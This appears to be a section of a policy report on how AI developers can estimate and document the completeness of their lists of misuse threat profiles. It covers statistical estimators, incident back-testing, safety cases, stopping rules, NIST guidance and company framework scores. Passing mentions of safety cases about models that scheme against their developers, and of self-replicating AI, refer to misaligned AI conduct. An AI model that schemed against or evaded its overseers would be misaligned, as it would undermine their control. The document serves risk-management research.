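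With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. A standard approximation gives a 95% range from no unseen profiles to about seven. The estimate also depends on how the developer decides whether two panels have found the same profile. If it decides that one of the eight shared profiles is really two different ones, the overlap falls to seven, the number of profiles found rises to 19, and the estimated total rises to 14 × 12 / 7 = 24. The developer should therefore fix its matching rule before anyone counts the overlap.

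A more serious problem is that some profiles are easier than others for every panel to find. Suppose there are 30 profiles in total. Each panel has an 80% chance of finding each of 15 familiar profiles and a 5% chance of finding each of 15 obscure ones. On average, each panel finds about 13, with 10 in common, so together they find about 16. The formula estimates the total at 13 × 13 / 10, or about 17, which implies that about one profile is missing when about 14 are.

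Experts with the same training can produce this error even if they never speak to one another, because they tend to miss the same things. Their lists overlap for reasons unrelated to how complete they are, and more overlap lowers the estimated total. Two panels of virologists may therefore give the developer a falsely reassuring figure.

Making the panels completely different causes the opposite error. If A consists of virologists and B of fraud investigators, they might share only one profile, and the formula would give 14 × 12 / 1 = 168. For a fairer estimate, the developer can recruit several people from each field and randomly divide them between the panels. Weidinger and colleagues point out that comparisons between exercises are more reliable when testers work from similar instructions, so both panels should also have the same brief, hours and model version. Even then, the estimate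 covers only what people from those fields could have found.

A developer that records each expert's findings separately can estimate how many profiles no expert named, using a formula Anne Chao published in 1984. If f1 is the number of profiles that exactly one expert named, and f2 the number that exactly two named, the estimate is f1² / (2 × f2). With nine profiles named once and six named twice, that is 81 / 12, or about seven. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies this kind of estimate to changes in prompts, treats it as a lower limit that tends to err low and holds only for the sampling process used. The result here therefore suggests that asking more people like these experts would eventually turn up at least seven more profiles.

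### The chance that the next report is new

Another, more practical estimate is the chance that the next misuse an expert reports will be one nobody has reported before. Suppose that experts have made 60 reports, each naming one profile, and that nine of those reports name a profile nobody else named. Only those nine would have been new to someone who had read the other 59 reports. The chance that the next report is new is therefore about 9 / 60, or 15%.

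I. J. Good published this estimate, known as Good–Turing, in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It measures the probability of seeing something new, not the number of profiles still missing. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), a language model answers the same question 15 times. The meanings already seen account for 79% of the probability, and the paper models the other 21% as 21 unseen meanings with a 1% chance each. Three unseen meanings with a 7% chance each would also add up to 21%. Similarly, a 15% chance of something new could come from a handful of profiles that experts often overlook or from hundreds that almost nobody would name.

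A developer who checks the figure after every session, hoping to stop when it looks low enough, will eventually see a low one by chance. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper limit that remains valid however often the tester checks it. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. With accurate labels, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

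Li and colleagues' method requires test sessions drawn from the tasks that real users will bring, or from another source whose difference from real use the tester knows exactly. A search for misuse meets neither condition, because experts' reports aren't a sample of what offenders will do, and nobody knows how much likelier a fraud investigator is than a fraudster to think of a given trick. The 15% therefore predicts what the next expert of the same kind will say, and it can't be corrected to predict what the next offender will try.

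### Why counting profiles misleads

All these estimates give a trivial profile the same weight as a catastrophic one. Suppose the 18 profiles found in the two-panel example account for 40 units of expected harm. Of the three still unseen, two account for almost none and one accounts for 100. The developer has found 18 of the estimated 21 profiles (86%), but its list covers only 40 of the 140 units of expected harm (29%).

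More sampling can't fully settle whether a list covers the most significant expected harms. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores how much harm a failure would cause. They explain that no sampling method can put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could cause unlimited damage. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* estimates the number of missing items, then estimates their value by fitting a curve to the values of the items already found. This is reasonable if the next item will resemble the last few, but eighteen frauds provide no basis for estimating the harm from a biological misuse that nobody on either panel was qualified to notice.

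The developer can still use the nine profiles that only one expert named to judge how serious the missing ones might be. If all nine are minor variations on well-known frauds, the unseen ones that similar experts might find are probably minor too. If one of the nine is the most harmful entry on the list, the developer nearly missed it and should ask several more people from that expert's field before trusting any estimate.

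### Testing an old list against new incidents

The most direct evidence comes from incidents. The developer takes a list it finished a year ago and collects every serious misuse that has come to light since, including misuse of other companies' models. Someone who didn't write the list then tries to match each incident to a profile. Suppose 17 of 20 incidents match, but the other three caused $12 million of the $20 million in total losses. The list then covered 85% of the incidents but only 40% of the harm.

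NIST recommends documenting how past risk assessments compare with the actual impact of comparable models, where that information is available. The comparison usually concerns profiles on the list, but with little extra work, assessors can also check which incidents had no profile.

The matching rule matters even more here than it did with the panels. A developer could report the 2025 espionage campaign as a success or a failure for its list, depending on how narrowly it reads the list. It should apply the same test as for a new lead, counting a match only if the profile's tests and protections would have dealt with the incident. It should report partial matches separately.

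Even an honest score can be too low or too high. Protections prevent some of the misuses on the list, so incidents will come disproportionately from outside it, which makes the list look worse than it was. Secrecy can make it look better, because some offenders may never appear in anyone's records. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) includes the possibility that serious attacks stay undisclosed among its doubts about an argument for a model's safety. The paper gives this doubt a 69% probability of holding, but the figure came from 50 copies of a small language model playing experts, so only the doubt itself deserves much attention.

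The test is weakest for the harms that matter most. If a type of attack is expected to succeed once in 250 years, the developer learns almost nothing from a year without one, and a perfect score on fraud doesn't make up for that. For rare harms, the developer can instead give a specialist a set of historical attacks and failed attempts, some from before chatbots existed, and ask whether the list would cover each one if the people involved had used the model. This tests whether the list covers the relevant actors, tasks and harms, but not whether it covers abilities that no one has had before.

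### Completeness uncertainty and safety cases

Nuclear engineers have dealt with missing scenarios for decades. US regulators divide the uncertainty in a risk analysis into three kinds. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty concerns whether the analysis represents the plant correctly. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the analysis leaves out, whether the analysts knew about it or not.

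This separation prevents the common mistake of treating uncertainty about listed threats as if it covered missing ones. Suppose a developer estimates that its listed profiles cause between $80 million and $120 million in total harm a year. That range reflects only doubt about the listed profiles, and widening it wouldn't account for missing ones. If the developer left a threat out on purpose, it can estimate an upper limit for that threat. For threats that nobody has thought of, nuclear regulators rely on safety margins, several independent barriers and monitoring. An AI developer's equivalents are measures that don't depend on any one profile, such as releasing a model gradually, watching for unusual accounts and keeping the ability to withdraw the model.

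The same problem arises in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In established safety engineering, people usually list the hazards before arguing that each one is under control. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) calls it surprising that a published argument about AI models that scheme against their developers lacked this step. A fuller example case later added a breakdown by risk pathway.

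In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) divide the claim that a model is safe into claims about separate areas, such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and add an explicit claim that this breakdown is adequate. For that claim to hold, the developer must have identified every major area of risk, and the combined risk must be acceptable as well as the risk in each area. They expect developers to support the claim mainly with assessments by third parties, including governments, and perhaps with methods such as STPA.

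Within cyber risk, Goemans and colleagues try to avoid listing everything by choosing the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities. They argue that a model that can't help with these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This is sound when harder misuses need more of the same ability, but not when a misuse needs a different one. For example, a model could be very bad at finding software flaws and still be very good at gaining the trust of accounts clerks.

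The template treats new kinds of cyber-attack separately, because nobody can list them in advance. The developer promises to monitor for them, revise the safety case and respond in time. Barrett and colleagues worked through a hypothetical example in which the company must detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. They noted that staff might not follow the emergency procedure under pressure. A developer that plans to publish the model's weights can't rely on monitoring and responding after release, so it needs a more complete list beforehand.

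A safety case can't be more certain than its claim to cover every serious threat. Barrett and colleagues calculated that if an argument depends on seven independent claims all being true, each needs 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. Suppose one of those claims is "we have identified every serious threat", and the developer is only 80% confident of it. Overall confidence falls to 0.8 × 0.993^6, or about 77%, and even perfect evidence for the other six claims would raise it only to 80%. Few developers could honestly claim even 80%, so a safety case should state this confidence separately, not just include it in the total.

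People who write a safety case want it to succeed, so they are poor judges of what it omits. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), writing a safety case encourages people to look for the smallest set of evidence that makes a credible argument, while risk modelling traces how harm could happen. The two work best together. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests reviewing safety cases alongside "risk cases", in which a team of outside experts sets out how the system could cause harm. Barrett and colleagues describe an external review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved attributed the discovery partly to the fact that the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

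### Signs of poor coverage and when to stop

Some warning signs don't require any calculation:

- The list's headings are the same as those in other developers' published policies.
- The first expert from a new field immediately adds two or three serious profiles.
- Nobody outside the company has ever rejected a reason for an empty cell.
- People can match recent incidents to profiles only by reading the profiles very loosely.
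- The model has gained a major new ability, such as speech, and the list hasn't changed.

The second sign is the most worrying, because other fields that the developer hasn't consulted may have just as much to add.

The search still has to end at some point. A developer that decides when to stop only after seeing the results will be tempted to stop when the release date arrives. It should therefore write a rule beforehand, for example:

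1. An expert other than the author has accepted the reason for every empty cell, or group of cells, in her field.
2. Two rounds in a row, each with three experts from fields the developer hadn't yet consulted, have added no profile worth more than 5% of the harm already listed.
3. Every serious public incident of the past year matches a profile in actor, tasks and harm.
4. No unresolved lead could involve mass deaths.

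The figures are a matter of judgement, and the second condition is weaker evidence than it seems. If six experts in a row find nothing important, the chance that the next one will could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence, because 0.61^6 is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 10% would take about 30 sessions in a row with no important findings. Both estimates assume that the next expert resembles the earlier ones.

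The rule is therefore mainly about where to spend money. Suppose another round costs $60,000 and has a 5% chance of finding a profile with $5 million of expected harm a year, half of which a protection could prevent. By the calculation used earlier for leads with weak evidence, the expected benefit is $125,000 in the first year, so the round is worth paying for. If the chance is only 2%, the expected benefit is $50,000, and the money would be better spent on protections for threats the developer already knows about.

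The same round would pay for itself if it had just a 0.012% chance of finding a missing profile with $1 billion of expected harm a year. The developer couldn't realistically run enough uneventful sessions to show that the chance was lower. In fields such as biology, this calculation would never justify stopping, so the developer should set a yearly budget and spend part of it on kinds of expert it hasn't tried.

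## Recording the work, updating the list and letting others check it

A good record lets someone who wasn't involved find out how the developer handled a possible threat, without having to interview anyone. Suppose that two years after a developer releases a voice model, a criminal group misuses it in a way that isn't on the developer's list. An investigator asks whether anyone had raised the possibility. The employee who ran the expert sessions has left. One of the experts remembers mentioning something similar, but the only surviving document is a note that "external experts reviewed the threat models". Nobody can tell whether the developer overlooked the threat, rejected it for a good reason, or rejected it because there was too little time before the release.

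### What to write down

In its 2025 draft, NIST suggests documenting three things about threat profiles: the list itself, how the developer selected the profiles and judged their coverage adequate, and a plan for updating the list. A developer that uses a different method should document it in similar detail and explain why it is at least as good.

NIST suggests a fuller record for safeguard red-teaming. For each exercise, it covers the risks in question, the goal, the team's expertise, resources, access and time, a summary of the results, and the team's own interpretation of them. Most of these items suit expert sessions equally well. Here is how they might look for the invented voice model:

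| Entry | Too vague to judge | Specific enough to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The list | "Current version: 41 profiles" | Numbered, dated versions, with a reason for every addition and removal |
| Choice of profiles | "Based on industry practice" | The grid of actors, tasks, abilities and harms, the reason for each empty group of cells, and who accepted it |
| Experts | "Leading specialists" | Two fraud investigators, a refuge advocate and two security researchers; who recommended and paid them |
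| Access | "Early access" | The exact model version, which safeguards were on, which tools it had |
| Time | "Extensive testing" | About 20 hours each, nine weeks before release |
| Instructions | "Asked to find risks" | The full brief, and the point at which each expert first saw the list |
| Rejected leads | Nothing | Each lead in the expert's words, the question it failed, who decided and when |
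| Updates | "Reviewed regularly" | A named employee, a date, and the events that force an earlier review |

Rejected leads are the easiest entries to lose. An accepted lead produces a test and a budget, which remain even if nobody keeps good notes, but a rejected lead leaves no trace unless someone writes it down. Readers need the rejections to judge the list, because choosing 41 profiles from 44 leads is a very different result from choosing 41 from 400.

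The developer can also learn from the leads it rejected. If five of them later turn up as real incidents, it can look for a common mistake. For example, its staff may have assumed in four of the five cases that no offender would have the patience. They should then recheck every other lead they rejected for that reason. NIST also suggests an internal summary of weaknesses in risk management and errors in earlier disclosures, and mistaken rejections belong there too.

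A file of rejected warnings might be damaging in court, and company lawyers may object to keeping one. But if the developer deleted the file, the expert would still have their memory and any notes, and a dated explanation that was reasonable at the time is probably easier to defend than no explanation. The developer should write the explanation when it makes the decision, because people who already know what happened tend to remember having had better reasons than they did.

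### What changed between NIST's drafts

In 2024, the third item in NIST's documentation for the list was a description of "any internal and external experts involved and their role in developing profiles". In 2025, NIST dropped that item and added the updating plan.

The plan is an improvement, because NIST had previously told developers to maintain a list without asking how they would do it. But whether coverage is adequate is a judgement, and readers need to know who made it. A developer could now produce all three documents without revealing that nobody outside its machine-learning team had read the list. NIST still wants developers to record the composition and expertise of red teams, so it evidently doesn't consider such information too burdensome. A developer can provide both the plan and a description of the experts, which might take half a page.

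NIST also changed its advice on who should receive information about risk management. In 2024 it wanted the recipients to be independent of the model's development and able to hold the developer to account, for example by publicly disclosing deficiencies. In 2025 it recommended sharing information with other developers, companies that build on the model and others "as appropriate", to advance the science of AI safety. Accountability is still one of the general aims, but a developer could follow the newer advice by exchanging information with competitors who expect it to keep theirs confidential.

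NIST had received comments from more than 70 experts on the first draft. One response came from the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development. It complained that NIST wanted developers to measure threat profiles "without providing guidance on how to develop or prioritize them", and asked that developers have flexibility in how they provide transparency. The AI Alliance later claimed that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations but didn't list them, so there is no way to tell whether it influenced either change.

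The request for flexibility is reasonable when a method depends on how a developer releases its model. For example, a developer that has published its model's weights can't monitor every user. But any developer can write down whom it consulted, even if it spoke to only a few people informally.

### Events that should reopen the list

In 2025 NIST advised developers to revise their risk estimates when they learn more about real-world harm, or when people outside the company become more or less vulnerable to it. For the list, it asked only for a plan to add profiles as research reveals new risks. A more useful plan would name the events that trigger a review and the parts of the list each event affects.

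| Event | What to recheck | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| New modality or tool | Every empty cell whose reason was that the model lacked the ability | A text model learns to speak |
| Jump in capability | Tasks the model used to do badly, slowly or expensively | It can now remember a correspondent for months |
| Reported incident, on any company's model | Profiles with a similar actor or task | A gang uses a rival's model to recruit accomplices |
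| Removed or weakened safeguard | Every judgement that relied on it | Trusted customers can switch off the check for a speaker's consent |
| Wider release | Which actors can reach the model, and what they can change | The developer starts selling fine-tuning |
| Change outside the company | Barriers that used to stop the offender | Banks stop telephoning to confirm new account details |

A new ability can mean a lot of work. The grid described earlier has six actors, eight tasks, five abilities and six harms, so a sixth ability adds 6 × 8 × 6 = 288 cells. Most will need only a shared reason, but the developer should allow time for them before the feature's release.

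"Jump in capability" is the hardest trigger to define. Next to each empty cell, the developer can write down what would have to change for the reason for leaving it empty to fail. Suppose the developer leaves out a fraud against very small companies because it wouldn't pay. Befriending each clerk costs a gang $40 in labour and model use, with a 0.1% chance of stealing $25,000, so the expected return is $25. The developer should reopen the cell if the cost falls below $25, or if the chance of success rises above 0.16%, because 0.0016 × $25,000 = $40. If a new memory feature cuts the cost to $15, the fraud becomes profitable even though the model is no better at persuading anyone.

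Small improvements can also add up without triggering a review. Suppose the developer reopens a profile whenever an update makes the model at least 25% better at a task. Four updates of 20% each would more than double the model's performance (1.2^4 is about 2.07) without any of them reaching that threshold. The developer should compare each new version with the one used at the last review, rather than with the previous one.

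A safeguard can also weaken unintentionally, for example if further training makes the model refuse less often. The trigger should therefore cover test results as well as decisions to change a safeguard.

Incidents are harder to collect for a model with published weights, because the developer can't see how people use it. The AI Alliance noted that finding them may mean going through media reports and social media accounts. This work is tedious and is unlikely to get done unless it is part of someone's job.

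Since people miss events, the list also needs to be reviewed on a fixed schedule. Stelling and colleagues report that Microsoft commits to re-evaluating its models at least every six months, to see how fine-tuning and new tools have improved them. The same interval would be sensible for the list, with an earlier review whenever an event warrants it.

Reviewers can also remove profiles, and a removal deserves a fuller explanation than an addition because testing and protection for that profile may stop. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their published commitments without clear justification. They point out that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted sensibly or lowered its standards.

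### What twelve companies promise in public

Stelling and colleagues, who scored 12 companies' safety policies, work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each policy from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, with 0% meaning that the policy didn't mention the subject. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The median for risk identification was slightly lower, at 16%, and OpenAI had the highest score, 32%. This part of the assessment covers classifying known risks, finding unknown ones and modelling how each could lead to harm. To do well on unknown risks, a company must commit to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, such as open-ended red-teaming. Every company scored 0% or 10% on this measure, and 10% means the company barely acknowledged the idea. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal new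 risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". None of the 12 companies said it intended to look for categories of risk it hadn't already named.

Several other criteria also bear on whether a threat list can grow:

| What the company commits to | Best score | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| A process for finding new kinds of risk | 10% | All 12 at 0–10% |
| Giving reasons for the risks it leaves out | Above 10% (Anthropic, OpenAI, G42) | Nine at 10% or less |
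| A structured internal process for spotting new kinds of risk after release | 50% (Meta, Cohere) | Nine at 10% or less |
| A way to add newly found risks to its risk models | 75% (Meta) | Ten at 0–10% |
| Letting outside evaluators report without interference | 0% | All 12 at 0% |

Meta promises more than most companies do. It describes periodic threat-modelling exercises and workshops, and allows for adding "entirely new risk domains" to its assessments. But Stelling and colleagues criticise its condition for adding a domain, which is that a model can carry out a threat scenario from start to finish. A model that makes one step much easier could do a lot of harm without meeting that condition.

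In its framework, Cohere says it excludes radiological and nuclear risks, and AI systems that act or copy themselves independently, because research on how likely these risks are is still immature. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere no more than 10% for its reasons, presumably because thin research doesn't show that a risk is small. Still, giving a reason is more useful to outsiders than giving none, because a nuclear specialist can read it and disagree.

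The scores measure what companies promise, and a company may do more or less than that. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in research from 2022, but Stelling and colleagues were unsure whether a practice that appears only in old research deserves credit. They also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. They scored whether a process exists on paper, not its quality, and they acknowledge that reasonable people might score some passages differently. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

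OpenAI's work with outside testers, described earlier, shows that some open-ended searching takes place. The low scores are therefore good evidence that companies avoid committing to it, but we can infer little from them about how much of it companies do.

Some of the results are also out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, and the company released a new version in February 2026, after the scoring had ended. They also left out a separate compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025, because they considered the older policy more comprehensive.

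### When a promise has legal force

Stelling and colleagues describe two sets of rules that refer to these frameworks. The European Union's AI Act places legal obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage risk, including from models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

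When a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, the wording matters. A developer that writes "we may consult outside experts" can comply without consulting anyone. A firmer version might be "Before each major release, at least six outside experts from three fields will each have 20 hours with the model, and we will answer every lead in writing." A regulator could check every part of that commitment, which is also why a cautious company might prefer the first version. Stelling and colleagues gave vague wording lower scores. They accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but they see that exposure as part of the accountability a framework should provide.

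The developer can limit its exposure by promising a process instead of a result. It controls how many experts it invites, how long they stay and whether it answers them, but it can't honestly promise to find every serious misuse.

Outside auditors can check this kind of promise. G42 commits to an external audit every year. In the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic committed to a third-party review roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. Such an audit could confirm that six experts each had their 20 hours but not that they were the right experts, so someone who knows the relevant fields also has to read the list.

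### Who may see what

Publishing everything would be dangerous in some fields, but keeping everything secret would leave nobody able to check the work. NIST recommends sharing threat profiles with other companies and the public, to build common knowledge and save effort. It makes an exception for classified or highly sensitive information that isn't widely known, and accepts that some details may have to go only to national security authorities. A developer could divide its record like this:

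| Reader | What they receive | What the developer holds back |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Headings and number of profiles; the experts' fields, hours and access; the number of leads accepted and rejected | Chains of tasks that would help an offender |
| Independent reviewers under contract | The whole list, the rejected leads and the reasons for empty cells | Technical details of hazardous pathways; survivors' personal accounts |
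| Other developers, and companies that build on the model | New pathways they could help to prevent | Safeguard defects that are still open |
| Government specialists with clearances | Hazardous biological, chemical and cyber pathways | Anything they don't need, such as survivors' personal accounts |

Most fraud profiles could be published in some detail, because banks and accounts departments can act on a warning and many offenders already know the trick. The case for publishing profiles is weaker in biology, where few people could use the details for defence and a single misuse could do enormous harm.

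If only a government agency sees a profile, the public can't tell whether the agency approved of it, objected to it or never read it. The developer can at least publish the number of profiles it has withheld, their general headings and the date it sent them to the agency. Better still, it can give a vetted reviewer the right to publish a short verdict without the details. For example, the reviewer might write that she read all 41 profiles and thought three were missing, and that the developer added two of them. This would restore some of the accountability that NIST wanted in 2024.

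If developers share their lists, each should finish its own before reading anyone else's, so that they don't all inherit the same gaps.

A developer can also prove later what its list contained without publishing the list now. It runs the file through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string on the day of release. Changing a single comma in the file would produce a completely different string, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the string. Two years later, the investigator receives the file, repeats the calculation and checks that the strings match.

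The developer must add random text to the file so that nobody can guess a short list and test the guess against the published string. It must also publish only one numbered string per release. Otherwise, it could prepare several lists and later reveal only the most flattering one. A match proves only that the file existed when the developer published the string and that nobody has changed it since.

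### Answering experts on the record

The developer has already promised each expert a written answer to their leads, and it can publish a summary of those answers without revealing anything hazardous. In an invented example, five experts submit eleven leads. The developer adds three profiles, corrects two, repairs two safeguards, puts three leads on the watch list and rejects one. It can then report that it acted on seven of the eleven leads.

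That figure could hide a poor response. Suppose the experts had called four of the leads urgent:

| | Acted on | Not acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | 3 |
| Other | 6 | 1 |

The developer acted on most of the minor leads but only a quarter of the urgent ones. Experts should therefore rate the urgency of their leads before they see the developer's answers, and the developer should publish the results separately for each rating. For each urgent lead it didn't act on, the developer should also explain why and say whether it rejected the lead or put it on the watch list.

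The expert should be able to publish a short reply beside that reason, so that readers can compare the two accounts if she thinks the developer misunderstood her. In 2025 NIST similarly suggested recording red teams' own interpretation of their results. Her contract should guarantee this right of reply, because none of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had publicly promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings, and embedded evaluators have also had disputes over editorial control.

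Publishing these numbers could tempt a developer to raise its acceptance rate by inviting agreeable experts or counting a change of wording as a corrected profile. An independent reviewer can discourage this by drawing a few leads at random each year, classifying them without seeing the developer's decisions, and publishing how often its classifications match the developer's. Experts may worry about looking foolish if a lead turns out to be wrong, so the published version should leave out their names unless they ask to be identified.
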